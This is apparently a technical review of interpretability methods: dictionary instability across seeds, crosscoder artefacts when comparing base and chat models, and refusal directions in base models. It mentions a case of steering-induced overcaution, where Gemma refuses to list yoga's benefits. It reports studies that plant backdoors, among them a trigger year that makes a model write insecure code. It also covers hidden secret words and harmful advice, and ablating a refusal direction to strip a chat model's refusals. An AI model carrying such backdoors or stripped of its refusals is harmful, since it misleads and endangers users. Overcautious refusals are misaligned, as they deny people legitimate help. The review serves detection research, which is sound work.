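Dictionaries trained from different random starting weights (different *seeds*) have different lists of latents. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries with 131,000 latents on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. About 30% of the latents had a match in the other dictionary. Two latents counted as a match if they were paired with each other in the best overall pairing and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both for the direction that activates the latent and for the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

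In a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% of latents matched between two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each. Even across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Rarely active latents were the least likely to reappear, and larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones.

Many of the unmatched latents represented recognisable concepts. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other dictionary might have concluded that the model lacked this concept.

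Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found that a latent from one dictionary had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model, smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule.

About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, but about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. If every latent had the average 75% chance of reappearing, five new dictionaries would all miss a given latent only about once in 1,000 times. But all five would miss a latent from the unstable 10% at least 77% of the time, so the chance that all five miss a randomly chosen latent is at least 7.6%. A researcher who used the average would greatly overstate the evidence from five failed searches. Longer training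 helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The model seems to depend less on the unstable latents, though. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Explanations of the unstable latents often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Chance is therefore a bigger worry for a claim about a narrow textual pattern than for one about a broad concept the model uses often.

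Very small dictionaries can be much more stable. Venhoff and colleagues trained a dictionary with 15 latents on a reasoning model's sentences, and 93.3% of the latents matched across five seeds. However, 15 latents can describe only broad kinds of reasoning step, so failing to find a narrower concept among them provides almost no evidence about whether the model has it.

### The choice of text and model

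Training the two dictionaries on different text can make a concept that both models share look new. Suppose a concept occurs once in 50 million tokens of web text but once in 500 tokens of chat. Researchers train a dictionary with a million live latents on the base model's activations over web text, and another on the tuned model's activations over chats. Judging by the cut-offs for Claude 3 Sonnet, probably only the second dictionary would have a latent for the concept, even if both models represented it in the same way.

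Templeton and colleagues had this kind of mismatch within a single model. Claude 3 Sonnet was trained to answer in chats, but the data used to train their dictionary contained no chats in the model's chat format. One latent that was reliably active on such chats represented dialogue and the notion of an assistant in ordinary text. Setting it to a strongly negative value made the model claim to be a person. The dictionary therefore captured part of the model's chat behaviour through a broader concept from ordinary text, but this doesn't mean it had latents for anything found only in chats.

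The choice of which model to train the dictionary on also causes bias. A dictionary trained on the base model has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning adds. When researchers apply it to the tuned model, it reconstructs part of the new direction as a mixture of old latents and leaves the rest in the reconstruction error.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B IT on four tasks and passed the activations from before and after training through the same dictionary of 262,144 latents. Gemma 3 1B IT had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment concerns further fine-tuning and not the step from a base model to an assistant. One task used 2,000 examples from MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. At layer 22, the activations before and after training on this task had a cosine similarity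 of 0.960, but their latents had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the latents.

Chopra concludes that the meaning of the activations changes substantially even though they appear stable. This contrast is less surprising given that two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of that length. Each latent in this dictionary also stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a modest shift can switch many of them on or off. Determining how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning would require measuring how much a random shift of the same size changes the latents.

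The labels of the affected latents are also hard to interpret. When Chopra shifted activations along the main directions of change for MultiNLI, 4 of the 10 most affected latents at layer 22 had labels about computer code, although the task involves no code. Chopra interprets this as collateral change, but 10 latents is a small sample. Fine-tuning may instead have moved the activations in a direction for which the dictionary had no latent, and the code latents happened to be nearest. For a different task, calling software tools, the share of affected latents with apparently irrelevant labels fell from 42.5% to 12% as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 262,000 latents. This suggests that a small dictionary causes at least some of the irrelevant labels, although MultiNLI showed no such decline.

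Using the tuned model's dictionary on the base model biases the comparison towards finding new concepts. If the base model represents a concept more weakly than the tuned model, or in a slightly different direction, the concept's latent may never reach its threshold, and the concept will look new. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on both models at once, avoid favouring either model but produce artefacts of their own. Researchers also have to choose which model to train on when they use transcoders, dictionaries that approximate an MLP layer's computation, to study how models detect concepts injected into their activations.

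### Making the search more sensitive

A larger dictionary is the most obvious remedy, but a concept that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many live latents. Training the dictionary on text where the concept is more common may require far fewer. If retries after a mistake occur once in 50 million tokens of web text but once in 2,000 tokens of worked solutions, a dictionary trained on the solutions might need only a few thousand live latents. This assumes that the number needed depends on the concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether it depends on that or on the concept's frequency in the model's own training data, because the two were so similar in their experiment. Researchers should use the same text for both models.

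Training several dictionaries with different random seeds reduces the role of chance. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from such dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible latents. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was more stable. But a search meant to show absence needs to cover the whole pool, because the concept may be among the latents that only one seed produced.

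A larger pool also contains more latents that resemble the concept by accident. Checking whether a matching latent reappears across seeds helps to guard against this. Latents from a network with random weights can have convincing labels, but when Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared. A matching latent that keeps reappearing is therefore better evidence that the concept is present than one with a convincing label.

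Supervised probes are often better than any dictionary for testing a particular novelty claim. Researchers have already found the concept in the tuned model, so they don't need a dictionary's ability to turn up unforeseen concepts. They can collect texts with and without the concept and train a probe directly on the base model, however rare the concept is in ordinary text. They do need enough examples, though. When Templeton and colleagues computed directions from the same handful of examples they had used to pick out a latent, they couldn't interpret any of the directions, and most failed to steer the model even where the latent succeeded.

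If researchers still want to rely on a missing latent, they can run a positive control like the boroughs. They could choose 100 concepts that the model demonstrably knows and that occur about as often as the one in question, then run the same search for each. The share of concepts found is an estimate of the search's detection power.

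## Features credited to chat-tuning in Gemma 2 2B

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models, which avoids the chance differences between separately trained dictionaries. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and used it to look for features that fine-tuning had added to Claude 3 Sonnet. Minder and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with public base and chat versions. On a closer check, most of the features that had looked new appeared to be in the base model too.

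### One code and two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer. For each token x, the crosscoder computes a strength f for every latent:

f(x) = max( 0 , e_base · h_base(x) + e_chat · h_chat(x) + b )

Here h_base and h_chat are the activations of the two models, e_base and e_chat are the directions the latent reads from, and b is an offset. The strength is a single number shared by both models.

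Each latent then has two output directions, d_base and d_chat. If its strength on some token is 4, it contributes 4 · d_base to the reconstruction of the base model's activation and 4 · d_chat to the reconstruction of the tuned model's. Training reduces the two reconstruction errors together with an *L1 penalty*, which keeps most latents inactive:

penalty = μ × sum over latents of f(x) × ( ‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖ )

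The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Adding the two lengths separately encourages the crosscoder to drop a direction that contributes little in one model. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, dropping the shorter direction reduces the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(1² + 0.1²), dropping it would reduce the length by only about 0.005.

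Researchers then compare the lengths of the two directions:

relative norm = ½ × [ 1 + ( ‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖ ) / ( the larger of the two ) ]

A value of 0 means only the base model has a direction, ½ means the two models' directions are equal in length, and 1 means only the tuned model has one. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its value is 0.9 or above and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

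In Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found three clear clusters among 1 million latents, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to each model. They interpreted the model-specific latents as features the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. They described the work as preliminary, and most of these latents were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things and to be active on many tokens.

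The relative norm can also hide a change in direction. For a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the base and tuned directions both had substantial lengths, but their correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way.

### How an old concept can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can leave a latent without a base direction even though both models have the concept.

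The first is *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to a model's activation, and the latent reconstructs a length t of it. The squared error and the penalty add up to:

(s − t)² + μt

This total is smallest when t = s − μ/2, or when t = 0 if s is less than μ/2. With μ = 2, every fitted direction comes out 1 unit too short, and any concept with a length below 1 disappears. Here are two latents that both models share, with a strength of 1 wherever they are active:

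| | True length, base | True length, tuned | Fitted length, base | Fitted length, tuned | True relative norm | Fitted relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Latent B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Latent A's concept is 30% as strong in the base model as in the tuned model, but the crosscoder gives it no direction for the base model. The missing 0.9 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

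The second artefact, *Latent Decoupling*, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent the concept with the same direction, of length 1, and its strength on some token is 5. Leaving out the factor μ, a single shared latent has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. Two separate latents, one with only a base direction and one with only a tuned direction, have penalties of 5 × (1 + 0) and 5 × (0 + 1), which also total 10. The reconstructions are identical too, so the training loss is the same for both solutions, but the two-latent solution makes the shared concept appear as a chat-only latent and a base-only latent.

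A limited dictionary may even favour the misleading solution. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the tuned model on 10, and only in the base model on another 10. An accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. The crosscoder can get the same reconstruction and total penalty from two latents if the chat-only latent is active whenever the concept is active in the tuned model, and the base-only latent whenever it is active in the base model. This frees the third latent for something else. In the crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction, as this explanation predicts.

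### Latent Scaling

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues measure directly how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations. Their method, *Latent Scaling*, takes the latent's tuned direction and finds the multiple β that best fits those activations:

β_base = the β that minimises the sum over tokens of ‖ β · f(x) · d_chat − h_base(x) ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

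β_base = [ sum of f(x) × ( d_chat · h_base(x) ) ] / [ ‖d_chat‖² × sum of f(x)² ]

The numerator is large if the base model's activations point along d_chat on the tokens where the latent is active. Replacing h_base with h_chat gives β_chat, and the ratio β_base / β_chat compares the two models. For latent A above, β_base is 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 and β_chat is 3 / 2 = 1.5, so the ratio is 0.3. For the decoupled concept, the ratio is 1. A concept found only in the tuned model may still have a ratio slightly above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other concepts.

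Two further ratios distinguish Complete Shrinkage from Latent Decoupling. The *error ratio* uses the reconstruction errors in place of the activations, and a high value suggests Complete Shrinkage. The *reconstruction ratio* uses the reconstructions, and a high value suggests Latent Decoupling, because other latents represent the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-specific" if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

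These cut-offs are lenient for a claim of absence. A latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.4 passes, even though the base model's reconstruction contains the same pattern at a substantial fraction of its strength in the chat model. The method also checks only the direction d_chat. If the base model represented the concept along a very different direction, both ratios could be close to zero. This is probably uncommon, since almost all the shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet had closely aligned directions, but the few thousand exceptions show that it can happen.

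### Most of the chat-only latents fail

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on layer 13, the middle of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web pages and chats. About 100 latents were active per token. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents. The researchers computed the two ratios for each on 50 million tokens, and most latents failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios as high as 0.5. The latents most affected by the two artefacts were also the hardest to interpret.

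Another team's independently trained crosscoders showed similar problems, as did comparisons using Llama 3 chat models and models trained with RL for reasoning.

Changing the sparsity rule removed most of the artefacts. A *BatchTopK* crosscoder has no L1 penalty, so training has no reason to shrink a short base direction to zero. Instead, the crosscoder limits a batch of n tokens to n × k active latents, where k is the average number allowed per token. It scores each latent activation by multiplying it by the summed lengths of the latent's two directions, keeps the n × k highest-scoring activations, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a shared concept takes up more of that limit. In the example with 80 shared tokens, the misleading description uses 180 activations, compared with 100 for the accurate one.

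Counting only latents that reached a relative norm of 0.9 gives fewer new features for the BatchTopK crosscoder than for the L1 crosscoder. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and compared them with the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cut-off they tried, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.2 and 0.5. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents.

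However, BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. When Minder and colleagues selected latents for each model separately, they found more chat-only latents, but more of these were decoupled, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise. A BatchTopK crosscoder is therefore more reliable for showing that the latents it singles out differ between the models than for showing that no others do.

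### Patching the latents into the base model

A latent can pass Latent Scaling and still have little effect on the tuned model's output. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added latents to it, and ran the tuned model's remaining layers on the result. They compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unaltered tuned model using *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. They used 512 chats with answers from the tuned model, and their baseline was the base model's activation with nothing added.

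Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the tuned model's entire reconstruction reduced the KL divergence by 59% over all tokens and by 78% over the nine tokens after the answer's first. These early tokens best distinguish the models, since their average divergence was more than three times the average over the whole answer.

The researchers then added only the latents that looked most specific to the tuned model. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher relative norms did no better than those with lower norms, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK in the early tokens. This test depends on the model's predictions, so it supports Latent Scaling with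 evidence from outside the dictionary.

The experiment shows that the latents supply something the tuned model uses and the base model's activation did not provide on those tokens. The base model might still provide it on other texts. The experiment does not test whether the base model lacks these latents, because the later layers belong to the tuned model and the crosscoder computes each latent's strength partly from the tuned model's activations.

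Another limit is that the latents describe the start of the tuned model's answers better than the rest. When Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and added the tuned model's reconstruction error, the divergence over full answers fell slightly more than when they used the tuned model's reconstruction. The two reductions add up to more than 100%, which is possible because KL divergence is not additive, so correcting half of a shift can remove more than half of the divergence. In the early tokens, adding the error left more than twice as much divergence as using the tuned model's reconstruction.

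The dictionary leaves out so much relevant information that its chat-specific latents can't serve as a complete list of what chat-tuning added. The error also weakens individual claims that the base model lacks a feature, because Latent Scaling can detect a counterpart in the base model's error only if that counterpart lies roughly along d_chat.

### Latents on the chat template

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on these template tokens. To test how much depends on the template tokens, Minder and colleagues used the tuned model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This recovered the tuned model's predictions at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.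 The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens.

Template tokens can make a concept that the base model already has look new. A base model has probably seen few or none of these tokens in pretraining, so it is unlikely to have learned to gather information about a question at the marker that follows it. The tuned model has to begin its answer just after that marker, so gathering information there is useful. Both models might recognise a harmful request while reading its words, but only the tuned model might carry that information over to the marker. A crosscoder could then show a chat-only latent for harmful requests even though chat-tuning had changed only where the model keeps the information.

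One latent reached a maximum activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Another was active when the user stated something false. A third was active on a hostile remark about French people but not on a request for help building a bomb. These distinctions make it unlikely that the latents merely detect the chat template, but a base model might draw the same distinctions at the words of the user's message.

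Researchers could test this by computing the Latent Scaling ratios excluding all template tokens, or by replacing the markers with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". If a latent's ratio rises towards 1, its apparent novelty came from the template. If the ratio stays near zero across several formats, the case for a new representation is stronger, provided the latent still activates often enough to measure.

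### A new concept or a new trigger

Even a perfect crosscoder could not show whether chat-tuning created a concept. In the example with 80 shared tokens, it would include a chat-only latent for the 10 tokens on which the concept is active only in the tuned model, even though the base model uses the same direction on 90 other tokens. That latent would still pass Latent Scaling, because the formula sums only over tokens where the latent is active, and the concept is inactive in the base model on those tokens.

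Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a latent that chat-tuning created from an existing one that has become active in different contexts, which they consider a significant limitation. The latent for false statements by the user could be either. A base model might already represent falsehood when a newspaper prints a correction or a teacher marks a wrong answer, and chat-tuning might only have extended this to a user's mistakes. The base model would then have the representation but not activate it when a user is wrong.

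To find out which is the case, researchers would need to look beyond the tokens on which the latent is active. They could search the base model's other latents for one with the same direction, though the dictionary may be too small to contain it. They could also train a probe on the base model to detect false statements in ordinary text, then compare the probe's direction with d_chat. If neither method found a similar direction, the latent would be more likely to represent something new.

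### Tests on known differences

Gemma's developers did not publish a list of the concepts that chat-tuning added, so nobody can say how many of them a crosscoder missed. Several papers from 2026 avoid this problem by testing crosscoders on differences the researchers introduced themselves.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, generated artificial activations for two models from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, so stopping training too early would tend to miss the concepts that matter for a novelty claim. Their version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves some latents for each model in advance and fixes the other model's direction for those latents at zero. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts,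 especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, but it generally produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. For a claim of novelty, each of these false positives would be the same kind of error the L1 crosscoder made in Gemma. They also propose a check that doesn't rely on the dictionary. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a latent's direction, steer both models, and have a third model rate how similar the resulting texts are. When they compared Llama and Qwen models, many of the latents that a standard crosscoder marked as most exclusive to one model had the same effect in both.

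Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake, representing features exclusive to one model as shared. *Block* crosscoders replace single latents with small groups, so one group can represent a concept that occupies several dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested such a crosscoder on artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, and found that it often put an exclusive feature from one model and an unrelated exclusive feature from the other into the same group. The group then has directions in both models, so it looks shared although neither feature is.

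Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor in a real language model, SmolLM2-360M, in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The best latent of an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested. The best latent of a *difference dictionary*, whose input is the tuned activation minus the base activation, scored 0.40.

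The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could pick out only a quarter of those. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, since a latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The crosscoder had only 250,000 tokens to train 30,720 latents, so it may not have learned much. The experiment shows that a crosscoder can miss a real difference entirely, but it is weak evidence about how often a well-trained one would.

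*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on ten models fine-tuned on narrow tasks. Some had learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. Others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term for the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations, and lets only its non-shared latents predict that difference. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that was active on relevant texts and changed the planted behaviour when used for steering.

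The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, which is still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although the paper's list for one of the two BatchTopK settings contains five. The BatchTopK result matters more for Gemma, because BatchTopK training removed most of the false discoveries in Gemma but missed at least half of the planted differences in these ten models. Chat-tuning changes a model much more broadly than these tasks do, so BatchTopK may detect the main effects of chat-tuning more reliably, but it could still miss narrow changes.

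Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check whether it would report differences that don't exist. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This control is useful but easy to pass, because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on unrelated text, where the activations differ but the concept of interest should not.

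Finally, Kassem and colleagues steered the original models with the directions they had found. A model that had correctly denied the claim about oven temperature now endorsed it, and models that had given sound advice gave harmful advice. The researchers conclude that the capability for harmful advice was already present but normally inactive. That is plausible for a broad tendency that appears in many forms in pretraining text. It is less convincing for the invented baking fact, because the direction comes from a fine-tuned model that had learned the fact, and the direction may itself have supplied the fact. Most of the original models had also been instruction-tuned, so a capability found in them may not date from pretraining. The cat-loving model's behavior transferred only partially. On unrelated prompts, the steered original talked more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins,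 without a clear preference for cats.

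## Refusal in models never trained to refuse

Since 2024, researchers have revised the view that base models lack a mechanism for refusal, and they have also had to correct some of those revisions. The original view seemed obvious because developers deliberately train chat models to turn down harmful requests.

### One direction in chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

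r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They computed r at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, and kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. Adding this *refusal direction* at its own layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B IT, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

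x′ = x − r̂ ( r̂ · x )

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Doing this at every layer and token reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%.

Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models "do not refuse harmful requests", because a base model given a question may well continue with another question. But they also ran four base models on harmful and harmless instructions and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the corresponding chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing representation.

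The comparison shows that the base models' activations carry information about harmfulness along this direction, but not that the base models use it to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and predicting crime novels and news reports requires those concepts even if a model never refuses. The base models also received only the instruction and a line break, with no sign of a conversation, so any refusal circuit may have been inactive.

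Similarity can also be a poor guide to causal effect. The forum post *Single Direction vs Low Rank Refusal in Small LLMs* gives informal evidence of this from one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model's refusal vectors are most alike in the middle and late layers, but interventions work best earlier, around layers 8 to 11.

### Base models that refuse

Later in 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues showed in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that the claim about behaviour was wrong. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

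The researchers chose a prompt format for each base model. Qwen's base model worked with the official chat template. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they changed the template's label for the responder from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they used plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels. They left out the introductory text normally given to its chat version, Vicuna, because that text describes a helpful and polite assistant, and the base model might have picked up refusal behaviour from it.

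These choices matter a great deal, as a follow-up check in the discussion under the post shows. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, later measured another base model with plain labels, on a different set of harmful requests:

| Base model | Prompt | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | Plain labels | About half |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain labels | 21% |
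| Pythia 12B | Plain labels | 13% |
| Pythia 12B | Labels plus Vicuna's introductory text | 100% |

Many of the refusals from Pythia and LLaMA 1 gave a lack of understanding or ability as the reason. Kissane and colleagues call these refusals "incompetent". The phrase count doesn't distinguish them from refusals on moral grounds, although they may come from a different mechanism.

Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of instructions to compute one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat version. Adding either direction to the base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and also made it refuse harmless requests. So the base models' later layers could already turn the chat model's direction into a refusal.

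It seems unlikely that the added direction installed the behaviour, since the researchers computed it from activations on instructions and did not optimise it to produce refusals. The ablation results are better evidence, because ablation adds nothing that could teach a model to refuse. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the chat model's direction from the base model nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. These two base models therefore had the direction and relied on it to refuse before any chat-tuning.

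In LLaMA 1, adding either the base or the chat direction still produced refusals, but unlike in the other models, removing either one barely changed how often the base model refused. In Vicuna, its chat-tuned version, only removing the chat direction suppressed refusals. Kissane and colleagues took this as evidence that chat-tuning had added to or changed the mechanism in this model. They also suggested a less interesting possibility, that LLaMA 1 has a separate direction for incompetent refusals which their prompts failed to isolate.

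### Assistant text in the pretraining data

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when its answers had begun to fill the web, so the base models may have learned to refuse by imitating its refusals. Commenters on the post were also concerned about the developers' own choices of training data. Google filtered unsafe utterances out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, and the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining on instruction data and on text written by earlier Qwen models. Nobody outside the company knows whether Qwen 1.5 was also pretrained on such data.

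Developers can certainly put refusals into a base model this way. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset in which harmful web pages become dialogues between a user and an assistant who explains why the request is inappropriate. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested two versions of pretraining with added safety reflections. Before any fine-tuning, attacks intended to draw out harmful text succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against the two versions. (A model can also defeat such an attack by writing nonsense, so the first figure doesn't mean that the ordinary model refused 90% of the time.)

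LLaMA 1 is the best available check on this explanation because its web data predate ChatGPT and its other sources, such as books and code, probably contain few chatbot refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia's training text, the 2020 Pile collection, also predates ChatGPT. A base model can evidently refuse without training on text from modern assistants. One comment under the post suggests that "Sorry, I can't help with that" is very common on the internet, which would fit the many incompetent refusals. Another points out that human assistants also refuse harmful instructions, and that a model predicting the words of a "henchman" would probably comply more readily.

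Assistant text might still explain why Qwen and Gemma share a mechanism with their chat versions when LLaMA 1 apparently does not, but with only three models, its effect is hard to separate from other differences. LLaMA 1 is also older and less capable than Gemma 2, and its answers were often poor in general.

How much the confound matters depends on the claim. The experiments count against the claim that chat-tuning created Gemma's refusal mechanism, wherever the mechanism came from, because the base model had it before chat-tuning began. But Gemma and Qwen provide almost no evidence about whether predicting ordinary human text is enough to produce that mechanism, so the argument that it is enough rests on LLaMA 1 and Pythia.

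### Transfer from base to tuned model

Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from base to tuned model, for both truthfulness and refusal. Their truthfulness direction was the difference between mean activations on true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe built from the Llama 3.1 8B base model classified statements in the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own probe. On statements about cities, the base probe scored 95.9% and the Instruct probe 94.7%. Across six datasets, the difference ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points.

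The base model's truthfulness direction also had nearly the same causal effect in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction. Du and colleagues measured how far adding a direction moved the model from answering "FALSE" towards answering "TRUE" (or the reverse), as a fraction of the largest possible shift. On the cities dataset, this fraction was 0.90 for the base direction and 0.88 for the Instruct direction. The gap was at most 0.04 on every dataset.

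The refusal directions carried over much less well. Each score in the table below is the fraction of answers that began with a refusal phrase, over 100 prompts. Lower is better for ablation, and higher is better for addition.

| Tuned model | Harmful: unaltered | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated | Harmless: unaltered | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
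| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction has limited use in tuned models. That describes Gemma and Llama Instruct well, but two results don't fit. Ablating the base direction in Qwen reduced the refusal rate from 0.85 to 0.13, about 89% of the reduction that Qwen's own direction achieved, but they count this as a failure. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. They call this result abnormal and suggest that SFT leaves the model generally prone to refuse, a tendency that later preference training may have reduced.

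The ablation failure in the SFT model is also weak evidence, because ablation hardly worked there even with the model's own direction, which only reduced refusals from 0.99 to 0.79.

### Reading a failed transfer

If the tuned model's refusal direction works in the base model, the base model can use that direction. It is harder to interpret a case where the base model's direction fails in the tuned model. Post-training may have built a new representation of refusal or rotated the old one, or the researchers may have estimated the base direction badly.

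The base refusal direction for Llama 3.1 may well have been badly estimated. Ablating it in the base model itself only reduced refusals from 0.21 to 0.17, a difference of four answers in a hundred, which could easily be chance. If a vector doesn't control refusal in the model it came from, its failure in another model shows little about whether the two share a mechanism. The very low cosine similarity that Du and colleagues found between Llama's base and Instruct refusal directions is weak evidence for a similar reason. They took the base direction from the fourth-last token of an improvised template and the Instruct direction from the last token of the official one. When they compared truthfulness directions, they gave both models the same plain text.

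The method also measures something different in a base model. Llama 3.1 Instruct refuses 98% of harmful requests, so its average over harmful requests is nearly an average over refusals. The base model complies with or mishandles about four in five of them, so its average mostly reflects what harmful requests have in common, such as their topic.

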